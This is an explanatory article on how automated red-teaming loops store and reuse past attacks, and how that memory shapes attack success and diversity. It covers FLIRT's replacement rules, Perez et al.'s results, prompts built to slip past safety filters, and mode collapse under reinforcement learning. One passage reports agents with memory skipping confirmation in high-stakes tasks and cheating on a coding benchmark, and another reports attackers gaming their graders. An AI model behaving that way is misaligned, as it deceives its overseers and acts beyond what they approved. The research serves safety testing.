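# How an automated attacker's memory policy shapes which failures it finds

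## What does an automated attacker remember, and why does it matter?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. To red team language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, people used to write prompts by hand and note which ones drew out a bad answer, which is slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used a second language model to write the prompts and collected tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot.

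Automated red teaming now usually runs as a loop. An attacker model proposes an input, the target model answers, and a judge (a classifier or a third model) decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The result influences the next proposal, so the loop needs some kind of memory. A memory policy determines which past attacks the loop stores, removes and reuses, and in what form the attacker receives them.

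These rules matter because an attack loop does not sample failures at random. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) warn that the failure counts from *CART*, a red-teaming system from Microsoft Research, are a poor guide to how often the target fails in ordinary use, because the search deliberately returns to weaknesses it has already exploited. The same bias affects models trained on the attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points out that an attacker that keeps applying similar attacks gives the defending model a narrower range of failures to learn from.

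### One turn of the loop

Suppose a tester wants to find questions that a chatbot answers with false facts. The attacker's prompt contains an instruction and a few example questions that have already produced errors. The attacker writes a similar question, such as what year a certain small-town bridge opened. The chatbot gives a year, the judge finds a different year in an encyclopedia, and the loop stores the question. On the next turn, the bridge question is among the examples, so the attacker is likely to ask for the date of another minor structure. After fifty turns, the tester may have a long list of wrong dates without knowing that the chatbot is just as unreliable on chemistry.

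Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, ran a search of this kind over 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions and correct answers from each chosen paragraph, and the target answered the questions. A paragraph counted as a failure when the target got more than half of its questions wrong. The first 40 paragraphs came from across the encyclopedia's main categories. The system then pooled the 50 paragraphs most similar to each earlier failure and tested 40 picked at random from the pool. The error rate rose during the search for all eight targets. It averaged 0.38, compared with 0.30 for an earlier method, AutoBencher, on the same number of questions.

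In this work, "resembling" means having similar embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If two embeddings are treated as arrows, the cosine of the angle between them is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Embedding distance is usually one minus that cosine. Researchers use it to retrieve similar items, as Song and colleagues did, and to measure how varied a set of attacks is by averaging the distance over all pairs.

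In the Wikipedia search the question writer never saw its old questions; memory acted only through the choice of the next paragraph. In many other loops the attacker reads its own past. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, attacked image generators with a small language model whose prompt held an instruction and four exemplars, that is, past attacks to imitate. At the start the exemplars were seed prompts, which people had written. The attacker relied on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Whenever two image classifiers flagged the resulting picture as unsafe, the new prompt became a candidate for one of the four places, and the next turn began from the updated list. (The list can work as a queue, a stack or a ranking.)

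The usual summary of such a run is the attack success rate (ASR), which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks that the judge deems successful. The paper also shows that the meaning of ASR varies between studies. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports both the share of test behaviours on which the first attack works and the share on which at least one of eight attacks works. These two figures can differ greatly. If each attack independently has a 20% chance of success, the first figure is 20% and the second is about 83%.

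The whole loop also depends on the judge, which only approximates the standard the tester cares about. In a loop with memory, a harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags can put its prompt among the exemplars, and the attacker then produces more like it. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this risk, in which an attacker can earn its reward by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target. A panel of judges is a partial remedy. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a system that records a success only when at least two of three judge models, each from a different company, agree.

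### Four decisions

Designers have to decide what to admit to the attacker's memory. FLIRT admits only successes, but failures also carry information. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) describes a loop that stops at the first success, so it carries forward only information from failed attempts. The target's own session produces a criticism of the failed attack, and the attacker receives it along with the attack history. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) store explanations of why an attack should work, and keep the refuted ones to steer later search away from them.

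A memory policy also determines what the attacker discards, if anything. When a prompt has room for only four attacks, each new attack replaces an older one. A database doesn't require this, and CART saves a full record of every round. Song and colleagues removed a paragraph from the searchable encyclopedia once it had produced a failure, which kept the search from repeating itself. They also stopped using a failure as a starting point if the paragraphs it led to had an average error rate below one half.

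Stored memories have no effect until the system retrieves them. It can retrieve them by similarity, as in the Wikipedia search, by score, or by a rule that deliberately spreads the effort. CART keeps an average risk score for each risk category and picks the next category partly by Thompson sampling, which chooses each option about as often as it is likely to be the best. Categories with many known failures therefore get more tests, while uncertain ones still get some.

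The last decision, how to show the attacker what the system has retrieved from memory, can reverse the effect of the other three. FLIRT presents past successes as a list to continue. Beutel and colleagues also showed the attacker past attacks, but asked for a new and different one, and during training they lowered the reward for any attack that resembled an earlier attempt. The same stored text can thus steer the attacker towards a tactic or away from it. CART falls between the two, because its attacker sees recent tests in the chosen category, with scores and the judge's reasons, so that it can build on them without repeating the same probe.

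### Where the memory sits

Mao and colleagues observe that automatic red-teaming methods "differ in what they retain for reuse". They differ partly in where they keep it. The attacker's prompt is the most immediate store and the smallest. An archive outside the prompt can hold thousands of attacks, from which the system draws a few at a time. A library of tactics holds descriptions instead of finished attacks. It might record, for instance, that a series of steps can remove a safeguard even though each step looks routine. Such an idea can carry over to a task where the messages from the original attack would make no sense.

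The attacker's own weights can also serve as its memory. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a reward more probable. Tava's attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours, with the judge's verdict as the entire reward, and an update then shifts the attacker towards what succeeded and away from what failed. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop that merges each round's changes into the attacker's weights and reloads the result for the next round. This kind of memory has no separate entries, so nobody can read which attacks it holds or delete one that turned out to be a judging error. The closest equivalent to forgetting is a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before training, which Tava and Perez and colleagues both use.

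An attacker can have memory in more than one place at once. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker of the same name that has memory in its weights from training against many defending models. It also has memory in its context, because it can test an attack on the target, read what happened and edit the attack. In one exercise it worked through ten tasks and carried lessons from one to the next.

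Wallace and colleagues also report a fairly direct test of how much in-context memory helps an attacker. They gave an attacker with fixed weights the same number of queries to the target, either as independent tries or as a sequence in which it could see earlier results. The success rate was higher with the sequence, and the gap grew with the number of queries. The sequential attacker saw its past attempts, the target's responses and feedback from judge models, so the gain can only be attributed to the three combined.

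### Tactic, topic and kind of failure

A loop can vary its attacks in one respect and not in another, so the phrase "diverse attacks" is ambiguous. In the search for false facts, asking a question with a false premise is one attack family, and burying the question in a long list is another. Bridges and chemistry are topics. Stating a false fact and giving out someone's private phone number are different failure categories. Red teams that look for harmful answers make the same distinctions, with harm topics such as fraud or violence.

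Beutel and colleagues gave their attacker a wide range of goals. Its attacks varied in topic, targeting different harms, but many used the same tactic, such as requesting a satirical opinion piece. Some systems now list topics and tactics separately from the start. AutoRISE begins with nine attack techniques and eight harm categories. CART has separate sets for what can go wrong, which capability the test exercises and how to build the test. Its risk categories include hallucination and excessive refusal as well as jailbreaks.

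Failure categories differ from the other two because the judge fixes them in advance. Perez and colleagues note that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation. In their own study, they put half a million generated questions to a chatbot, and a classifier for offensive language flagged 18,444 of the replies. They then searched the replies to the same questions for any run of 13 words that also appeared in the chatbot's training data, and found 1,709 cases of leaked text. A loop that stored only what the offensiveness classifier flagged would not have kept a question that drew out a leak unless the classifier also flagged the reply. Perez and colleagues list five kinds of harmful behaviour, including leaked data and invented contact details, and they needed a separate detector for several of them.

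### The pool of 2022

The same study contains an early and very clear example of a memory policy. The attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was a chatbot built on the same model. The attacker first wrote half a million questions, given no examples, only the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The classifier gave each of the chatbot's replies a score *r* between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be offensive. The failure rate was 3.7%.

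In the next stage, which Perez and colleagues call stochastic few-shot generation, the attacker's prompt included five questions from this pool. The chance of picking a question was proportional to e^(*r*/*T*), where *r* is the question's score and *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1, a question with a score of 1 is only 2.7 times as likely to enter the prompt as one with a score of 0. At *T* = 0.1, the main setting, it is about 22,000 times as likely. Almost any question can enter the prompt at a high temperature, but as the temperature falls, the selection comes close to including only successes.

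Perez and colleagues compared this method with two that store the memory in the attacker's weights: fine-tuning on the questions that had worked, and reinforcement learning with a stronger or weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measured variety partly with Self-BLEU, a score that is higher when a method's questions share more wording.

| Method | Where the past sits | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
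|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | nowhere | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot, *T* = 0.1 | prompt | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successes | weights | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.4 | weights | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.35 | weights | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.3 | weights | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

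Adding exemplars to the prompt doubled the success rate and barely reduced the variety of questions. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate much further but made the questions less varied. At the weakest penalty, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, an approach that worked well. This narrowing to a few similar attacks, when other effective ones exist, is called mode collapse.

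In the temperature experiments, which used a smaller attacker of 7 billion parameters, offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4% as *T* fell from 1 to 0.001. Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the questions share, hardly changed, so by that measure the attacker succeeded more often with little loss of diversity. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. The attacker had moved towards open provocation, which Self-BLEU did not detect.

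The pool never grew because new successes were not added to it, a limit that later designs try to remove. Mehrabi and colleagues point out that if the first batch contains no effective attacks, the attacker won't find any at any temperature, whereas a loop that reuses its own successes can start from a handful of seeds and improve.

The trade-off between success and variety is less clear-cut with newer models, but it persists. When Beutel and colleagues attacked GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, plain reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time with a diversity score of 0.02, while prompting with a single example succeeded 1% of the time with a diversity score of 0.24. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a weaker trade-off. An untrained model's successful attacks were still slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers, but trained attackers that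 succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied successes.

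## What happens when past attacks are kept as a queue, a stack or a ranking?

FLIRT's list of four exemplars changes during the run, unlike the fixed pool behind the few-shot sampling of 2022. Mehrabi and colleagues tried four rules for deciding whether a new success enters the list and which exemplar it replaces. The choice of rule has a large effect, because a prompt that has left the list can influence the run only through later prompts that imitated it.

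### The four rules

In a first in, first out (FIFO) queue, a new successful attack joins at the end and the oldest exemplar drops out. In a last in, first out (LIFO) stack, a new successful attack replaces the most recent exemplar, so the other three stay the same for the whole run. Neither rule depends on how badly the target failed.

The scoring rule gives every exemplar a score, and a successful new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring exemplar if its own score is higher. Scoring-LIFO combines scoring with the stack, so a new prompt can replace only the top exemplar, and only if the exchange improves the list. Because such a stack might go unchanged for a long time, Mehrabi and colleagues added a forced replacement. After four iterations without a change (five in their text experiments), the new prompt replaces the top exemplar whatever its score.

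The scoring rule has a general form that allows for several goals at once. Let *X*ₜ be the ordered list of *m* exemplars at turn *t*. (The order matters because it affects what a language model writes next.) The loop makes *m* more lists, each with the new success in place of one exemplar, and keeps whichever of the *m* + 1 lists has the highest weighted total:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = argmax [λ₁*O*₁(*X*) + λ₂*O*₂(*X*) + … + λₙ*O*ₙ(*X*)], where *X* ranges over *X*ₜ and its *m* one-item replacements

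Each *O* is an objective and each λ is its weight. The effectiveness objective adds up the scores from two image classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, which estimate the probability that a picture is unsafe:

*O*(*X*) = Σ [NudeNet(*x*) + Q16(*x*)], summed over the exemplars *x* in the list

The diversity objective adds up the embedding distances between exemplars:

*O*(*X*) = Σ [1 − cos(*x*, *y*)], summed over all pairs of exemplars *x* and *y*

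If effectiveness is the only objective, the loop just has to compare the new prompt with the weakest exemplar. If diversity also counts, an exemplar's value depends on the other three, so the loop has to work out the total for five lists: the current one and the four made by replacing one exemplar with the new prompt.

Suppose the four slots, from oldest to newest, have effectiveness scores of 0.60, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and a new success scores 0.55.

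| Rule | Exemplar that leaves | List afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 0.60 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.55 | 2.05 |
| Stack | 0.70 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.50, 0.55 | 1.95 |
| Scoring | 0.30 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.70 | 2.35 |
| Scoring-LIFO | none | 0.60, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 2.10 |

The list's total score was 2.10 at the start. The queue and the stack both lowered it by discarding an exemplar that was better than the new one, which scoring can never do. Scoring-LIFO compared the new prompt only with the exemplar on top, so the weakest exemplar stayed in the list. If Scoring-LIFO's stack had already gone four turns without a change, the policy would have been forced to replace the top exemplar, producing the same list as the plain stack.

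Now suppose the new prompt is nearly a copy of the exemplar that scored 0.70. These two are 0.1 apart, and every other pair of prompts is 0.8 apart. Scoring on effectiveness alone still admits the near-copy in place of the 0.30 exemplar, and half the list then consists of one idea. The swap adds 0.25 to total effectiveness but reduces the sum of pairwise distances from 4.8 to 4.1. If effectiveness has a weight of 1, the loop rejects the near-copy when the diversity weight is above 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36.

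### Results on Stable Diffusion

The attacker in the main experiment was GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The targets were the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four versions of Safe Stable Diffusion, whose safeguards range from weak to maximum. Mehrabi and colleagues ran each rule for 1,000 iterations from each of three sets of seed prompts. Scoring used only the effectiveness objective. An attack succeeded if either classifier labelled the picture unsafe. The researchers measured diversity by the percentage of unique prompts, which is crude because two prompts that differ by one word both count as unique.

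These are the averages for plain Stable Diffusion. The last column follows from the other two by arithmetic.

| Rule | Success | Unique prompts | Different successful prompts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 85.2% | 57.1% | 423 to 571 |
| Scoring-LIFO | 69.7% | 97.3% | 670 to 697 |
| Stack | 63.1% | 94.2% | 573 to 631 |
| Queue | 54.2% | 40.3% | at most 403 |
| Few-shot sampling | 33.6% | 97.8% | 314 to 336 |

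In the scoring row, 852 of the 1,000 prompts succeeded and 429 repeated an earlier prompt. The run therefore had 571 different prompts, and between 423 and 571 of them succeeded. The lower figure assumes that every repeat was a success.

Scoring had by far the highest success rate, but scoring-LIFO found more different prompts that worked, and the stack found at least about as many. The gap is wider on the model with medium safeguards. Scoring succeeded 90.8% of the time there, but only 30.8% of its prompts were unique, so it found at most 308 different successes per 1,000. Scoring-LIFO succeeded only 56.3% of the time but found at least 514. A tester who wants a long list of failures to fix should therefore not choose a rule by its success rate.

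The queue did better than scoring on one target, the model with maximum safeguards, where it succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 41.0% for scoring. I would not read much into this 5.7-point lead, because the standard deviation across the three seed sets was 21.4 points for the queue and 11.9 for scoring.

 Scoring was the steadiest rule on the models with weak, medium and strong safeguards, with standard deviations between 1.9 and 7.6 points.

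### Why a queue drifts and a stack stays put

In a queue, four successful attacks push out every human-written seed. At the average success rate on plain Stable Diffusion, that takes seven or eight of the run's 1,000 turns. After that, the attacker imitates only its own output. Mehrabi and colleagues expected the prompts to drift from the testers' original intent and become less effective.

A queue can also fill up with copies of one prompt. If the attacker copies one of its exemplars and the copy succeeds, the copy joins the list, and after four such successes the list holds the same prompt four times. Only a different successful prompt can then change the list, and an attacker shown four identical examples is unlikely to write one. Something like this probably happened when Mehrabi and colleagues replaced GPT-Neo with BLOOM, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Against the model with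 weak safeguards, the queue's attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time, but only 3.1% of the prompts were unique, or about 31 in 1,000 attempts.

The runs with Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter switched on fit the same explanation. The queue had a success rate of 80.9% with 5.8% unique prompts against weak safeguards, and 77.7% with 17.5% unique prompts against maximum safeguards. Against strong safeguards its success rate was only 11.9%, but 90.8% of its prompts were unique. A queue seems either to settle on a prompt that works and repeat it, or to keep trying new prompts without finding one that works.

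Scoring can have the same problem, since a copy of the best exemplar scores about as well as the original and so replaces the weakest one. With BLOOM and weak safeguards, only 3.9% of prompts were unique under scoring, nearly as low as under the queue. Mehrabi and colleagues attribute the repetition to the attacker finding one strong prompt and then producing the same or similar ones.

But how often scoring repeats prompts also depends on the attacker model. With Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring succeeded 82.2% of the time on plain Stable Diffusion, and 98.1% of its prompts were unique. The stack did worse on both, at 61.2% and 78.4%. Mehrabi and colleagues describe the results for BLOOM and Falcon as similar to those for GPT-Neo, which is true of success rates but not of diversity. They ran these tests from a single seed set, so luck may account for part of the difference.

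A stack avoids drift because three of its four exemplars are always human-written seeds. A poor prompt on top does limited harm, and the next success removes it. The new prompts keep the seeds' intent but not necessarily their wording. Across the different rules, many generated prompts had little word overlap even with the nearest seed.

The drawback is that a stack can replace only the seed on top, so any bad seeds below it stay. On plain Stable Diffusion, its success rate had a standard deviation of 26.7 points across seed sets, about twice the figure for scoring. Scoring can discard weak seeds and build on whatever works. When Mehrabi and colleagues started it from four seeds that produced no unsafe pictures, it still succeeded more than 40% of the time, and with two working seeds its success rate passed 90%.

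Seeds affect even scoring. On plain Stable Diffusion, scoring succeeded 93.2% of the time when the seeds described the unwanted picture in detail. The rate fell to 79.3% with less detailed seeds, and to 69.5% when the instruction was also less detailed.

### The price of a second objective

Mehrabi and colleagues added the diversity objective to make scoring less repetitive. They kept the weight on effectiveness at 1 and gradually raised the weight on diversity, which increased the share of unique prompts but lowered the success rate. They present this trade-off as a curve for each target, so a tester can choose a point on it, but no single weight suits every model.

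The diversity objective compares only the four prompts currently on the list. If a prompt leaves the list at turn 100, nothing discourages the attacker from writing it again at turn 500. The list can therefore be varied at every turn even if the attacker keeps repeating earlier prompts over the run.

Mehrabi and colleagues report figures for a different second objective, which favours prompts that a toxicity classifier rates as harmless. These prompts are useful for testing filters that check the prompt before it reaches the image generator. With a weight of 0.5 on this objective, the share of toxic prompts on plain Stable Diffusion fell from 82.7% to 6.7%, and the success rate fell from 93.2% to 53.6%. On the model with weak safeguards, the share of toxic prompts fell to zero and the success rate rose from 84.7% to 98.2%. On the other three models, the success rate fell by 9 to 17 points.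 A second objective therefore usually lowers the success rate, but its effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

### A noisy judge and a text target

Mehrabi and colleagues tested how much the judge's errors matter by reversing a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the classifiers' verdicts on plain Stable Diffusion. Scoring remained the most successful rule at all three levels, with success rates of 89.0%, 87.9% and 77.6% respectively.

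The fall may be mostly due to miscounting. If a method really succeeds 93.2% of the time and a fifth of the verdicts are reversed, the recorded rate will be about 76%, even if the attacks are no worse. The same effect would explain why few-shot sampling appeared to improve with more noise, from 36.7% to 40.5%, since reversing verdicts raises the recorded rate of a method that usually fails.

Random errors are also easier to withstand than consistent ones, because a judge that flags one harmless prompt at random will probably not flag the next one like it. The noise test doesn't cover a judge that always mistakes a certain kind of harmless picture for an unsafe one.

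The queue's success rate in this test was 39.0% with 5% noise, 72.6% with 10% and 39.6% with 20%. Adding noise can't plausibly have raised the rate by 33 points and then lowered it again, so most of the swing must come from chance. Single runs can therefore mislead, and the BLOOM and Falcon comparisons, which also used one seed set, call for the same caution.

In the experiment on text, GPT-Neo attacked another copy of GPT-Neo, and a classifier called ToxiGen judged whether the replies were toxic. Scoring-LIFO had the highest success rate, at 52.4%, with 95.3% unique prompts. The corresponding figures were 50.9% and 84.8% for scoring, 46.2% and 94.4% for the stack, and 38.8% and 93.8% for the queue. Few-shot sampling succeeded only 9.9% of the time. Scoring may have lost its lead because Mehrabi and colleagues' formula for effectiveness on text uses the toxicity of the prompt, whereas success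 depends on the toxicity of the reply.

### The same rules with GPT-3.5

*Be a Multitude to Itself* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the four rules again as baselines for its own system, RTPE. The attacker was GPT-3.5, which is much more capable than GPT-Neo, and the seven targets were chat and language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen. GPT-3.5 also judged the answers, and it agreed with human judges on 92% of a sample of 240.

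Li and colleagues measured diversity by both Self-BLEU and embedding distance; more diverse prompts have a lower Self-BLEU and a higher embedding distance. The last three columns give averages over three seed sets, with GPT-3.5 as the target and 240 prompts per run.

| Rule | Success, seven targets | Success, GPT-3.5 | Self-BLEU (lower is better) | Embedding distance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
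| Scoring | 45% | 58% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Queue | 47% | 51% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Scoring-LIFO | 32% | 45% | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Stack | 32% | 31% | 0.80 | 0.33 |

In both studies, scoring succeeded often, and its success rate depended little on the seeds. In Li and colleagues' test, that rate stayed between 57% and 59% across the seed sets, while the queue's ranged from 38% to 57%.

The diversity results differed between GPT-Neo and GPT-3.5. With GPT-Neo, scoring was one of the most repetitive rules, and the stack and scoring-LIFO were among the most varied. With GPT-3.5, scoring was the most varied of the four on both measures, and the stack and scoring-LIFO had the most repeated wording. The contrast was sharper on the first seed set, where Self-BLEU was 0.94 for the stack, 0.91 for the queue and 0.65 for scoring.

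Part of the disagreement comes from how diversity is measured. A stack shows the attacker the same three exemplars on every turn, so the attacker can easily produce prompts that are all unique but share most of their wording. Such a run is varied when measured by the number of unique prompts but repetitive when measured by Self-BLEU.

The reversal for scoring is harder to explain. GPT-3.5 may be less prone than GPT-Neo to copying an example word for word, and copies have less time to fill the list in a run of 240 prompts than in one of 1,000. Neither study tested these explanations, but FLIRT's results with Falcon, where scoring produced very few repeated prompts, suggest that the attacker matters at least as much as the rule.

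Li and colleagues also questioned whether a list should contain only successes. RTPE shows its attacker one high-scoring prompt, labelled as a good example, and one low-scoring prompt, labelled as a bad one. Attacks written this way succeeded 80% of the time against GPT-3.5. Replacing the bad example with a second good one lowered the success rate to 68% and made the prompts slightly less varied.

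### Newer attackers

The attackers in these comparisons all date from 2023 or earlier, and all except GPT-3.5 have at most 7 billion parameters. No one seems to have directly compared the four rules using an attacker from 2025 or 2026. More recent work uses either FLIRT's whole loop or only one of its rules.

Amazon, where FLIRT originated, adopted the loop for its products. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes a version that starts from seeds chosen by human evaluators and passes each round's successful prompts to the next. The company used it across several languages and types of media, also to find harmless requests that the models wrongly refused.

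*FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026), a successor to FLIRT by its first author and others at Meta, replaced the short list with a log of every attempt, successful or not, from which the system draws examples. The full version holds conversations of several turns, but they also tested a version limited to one turn, like FLIRT. Against Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, this version succeeded 13.7% of the time with a diversity score of 0.275, compared with 12.8% and 0.266 for FLIRT. When people judged 250 attacks from each system, they found 15 successes for FERRET and 12 for FLIRT. Such small differences give little reason to think that the log alone was an improvement.

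Which examples the system drew from the log mattered far more. Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them in the multi-turn version. The success rate was 33.0% with only past successes, 21.7% with a random mix of labelled successes and failures, and 16.2% with only failures.

This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding, that a bad example helps, if an attacker needs some successes to imitate and can also use a failure shown beside them. RTPE always pairs a bad example with a good one, whereas a random draw from a log of mostly failed attempts will often contain few or no successes. The comparison in *FERRET* covers only success, so it doesn't establish whether showing the attacker only successes made its attacks more alike.

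Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) also tested FLIRT's scoring rule on newer image generators in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*. They looked for prompts that seem harmless but lead to harmful pictures, using a 7-billion-parameter attacker, LLaVA-v1.6. They changed the score so that a harmful picture raised it and a harmful-looking prompt lowered it. An attack counted only if the prompt also passed a text filter. With Google's Gemma 3 as the judge, scoring succeeded about 50% of the time on both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-schnell, compared with about 58% on each for their own system, AdvPIE.

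AdvPIE also ranks past attacks, keeping the prompts that led to the most harmful pictures, and it compares the scores of the two latest attempts. When Ma and colleagues removed this guidance in a test on one category of harm, the success rate fell from 37.7% to 21.8%. That was lower than the 27.3% they measured after removing all of the judge's structured feedback, including its written reasons. They suggest that without past successes to guide it, the attacker drifts towards prompts that are either ineffective or too explicit to pass the filter.

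The absolute success rates in this study depend heavily on the judge. For FLIRT's scoring rule on FLUX, the rate was 49.3% with Gemma as the judge, 40.5% with a second model, LLaVA Guard, and 0.9% with Google's SafeSearch, which looks for a narrower range of content. Three human annotators also checked a sample of the prompts and pictures and, by majority vote, counted 5% as successful attacks.

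## Why does an attacker that learns from its successes start repeating itself?

FLIRT's queue and ranking could both fill up with copies of one strong prompt. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning store their memory in their weights instead of a list, but their attacks also become more alike. This repetition, called mode collapse, therefore doesn't depend on where the attacker stores its memory. It can start from a small difference in success rates that compounds, or from chance alone.

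### Two toy models

Both of these are toy models. They leave out almost everything about real attackers, and their numbers are illustrations rather than predictions.

In the first model, an attacker has two attack families. Family A succeeds 50% of the time and family B 40%. The attacker begins by using them equally. In every later round it uses each family in proportion to that family's share of the last round's successes. If the first round has 100 attacks, A produces 25 successes and B produces 20, so A makes up 56% of the second round. The odds of A against B grow by the same factor each time:

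odds after *n* rounds = (0.5/0.4)ⁿ = 1.25ⁿ

After ten rounds the odds are 9.3 to 1, and A makes up about 90% of the attacks. After twenty rounds it makes up 99%, so the attacker has almost stopped using a family that works 40% of the time. The overall success rate rises only slightly, from 45% to 49% in the first ten rounds.

In the second model, the two families are equally good. The memory has four slots and starts with two holding A and two holding B. Each replacement picks two slots at random, possibly the same one twice, and copies the attack in the first over the attack in the second. The number of slots each family holds changes at random until one family fills all four, after which the other can never return.

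This takes about nine replacements on average. From an even split, half of all replacements change the balance, so the first change takes two replacements on average. From a split of three to one, three in eight replacements change the balance, so the next change takes 8/3. Half of those changes remove the minority family, and the other half restore the even split. If *T* is the average time from an even split, then

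*T* = 2 + 8/3 + *T*/2, so *T* = 28/3 ≈ 9.3

A loop that succeeds half the time would reach that point in about 19 turns. A larger memory delays it considerably, because the number of replacements needed grows roughly with the square of the number of slots. Eight slots take about 41 replacements, and forty take about 1,090.

Another difference between the two models is that family B can recover when success rates compound, because it becomes rare but never disappears. Suppose that after ten rounds the target learns to resist half of the A attacks that used to work, so that A succeeds only 25% of the time. A's share then falls from 90% to just under half over the next five rounds. In the four-slot memory, B can't return once it has gone, even if it would succeed more often than A.

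### Imitating retrieved experience

The four-slot model assumes that an attacker copies what it sees. Studies of language-model agents outside red teaming support a milder version of this assumption. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes "experience-following", the tendency of an agent to act on the records it retrieves. The researchers compared several rules for adding records to the memory of an agent called AgentDriver. For each rule, they also ran a variant that retrieved the same examples but replaced the agent's output with the correct one. The agent performed worse from the start without these corrections, because errors in old records affected new tasks and then entered the memory again.

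Storing general lessons instead of finished attempts doesn't necessarily break this cycle. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) examines agents that summarise their experience in written lessons. A faulty lesson influences the agent's next attempts, and the agent draws its next lesson from those attempts, so the fault can return even if the agent never reads the old lesson while writing the new one.

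More capable models don't reliably avoid the problem. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) compared six frontier models, including Claude Fable models and GPT-5.6, with and without memory of earlier sessions. After users asked the agents to skip confirmation in minor coding chores, the agents also skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks. Notes from legitimately repairing outdated tests made the agents cheat more on a coding benchmark, and the increase was larger for the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models.

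None of these three studies measured the variety of attacks. They make it plausible that a current attacker would rely too heavily on its exemplars, but they can't show how quickly its attacks would become less varied.

### How training stores successes in the weights

Several recent attackers learn through group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each behaviour that the tester wants to draw out of the target, the attacker writes a group of attacks and the judge scores them. Each attack then receives an advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

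*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attack *i*, *r̄* is the group's average reward, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes the text of attacks with a positive advantage more probable, and the text of those with a negative advantage less probable. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, a group of 16 attacks gives these values:

| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
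|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, but the formula doesn't account for whether two successes resemble each other. If the attacker writes 16 versions of the same attack and all of them work, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't push the attacker towards anything different.

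GRPO can also favour a tactic just because it is already common. Suppose a group has 16 attacks, of which six use a fictional framing and two ask for a change of format. These eight succeed and the other eight fail. Each success has an advantage of +1, so the fictional framing receives a total advantage of 6 and the change of format receives 2, although both worked every time.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this effect comes from reinforcement learning's usual goal of maximising average reward. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) summarises the argument as a "rich-get-richer" feedback loop, in which the more probable an outcome already is, the stronger its learning signal. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tested the idea in a simulation with three correct outputs, small enough to track every probability. Under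 GRPO, the probability eventually concentrated on whichever of the three started out most likely. Unlike the first toy model, this process does not require a difference in success rates.

The same narrowing appears in language models trained on other tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) used problems with several correct solutions, from code to planning, and counted solutions as different only if they differed in more than wording. Training with either GRPO or a variant of it substantially reduced the variety of correct solutions at three model sizes.

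Learning from successes seems to cause the repetition. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) tracked a model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Entropy collapsed quickly when GRPO trained the model only on successful answers, but stayed high when it trained only on failed ones. This is probably because a failure makes one output less probable without favouring any particular replacement.

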